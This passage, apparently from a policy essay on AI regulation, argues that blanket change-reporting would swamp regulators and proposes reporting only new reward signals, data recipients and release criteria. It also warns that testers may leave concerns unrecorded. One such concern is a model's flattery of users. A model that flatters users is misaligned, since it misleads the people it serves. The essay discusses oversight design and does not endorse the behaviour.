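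Regulators could also receive more reports than they can use. If six companies each reported 100 changes a week, a regulator would get 31,200 reports a year. Ten reviewers would have about 40 minutes for each report, and a new reward signal could pass unnoticed among the bug fixes. Reporting requirements should therefore depend on the kind of change. A company could keep the full log and report only new reward signals, new recipients of data and new measures for approving a release.

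A less obvious danger is that people inside the company will write less down. An expert tester who knows that the FTC or a plaintiff's lawyer may one day read her comments could decide not to mention that a model feels slightly off. Her manager might prefer that too. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it probably doesn't cover a worry about flattery. Regulators could reduce the problem by treating a recorded objection as a sign that the review is working, and by penalising companies for having no record of dissent rather than for having overruled it once.
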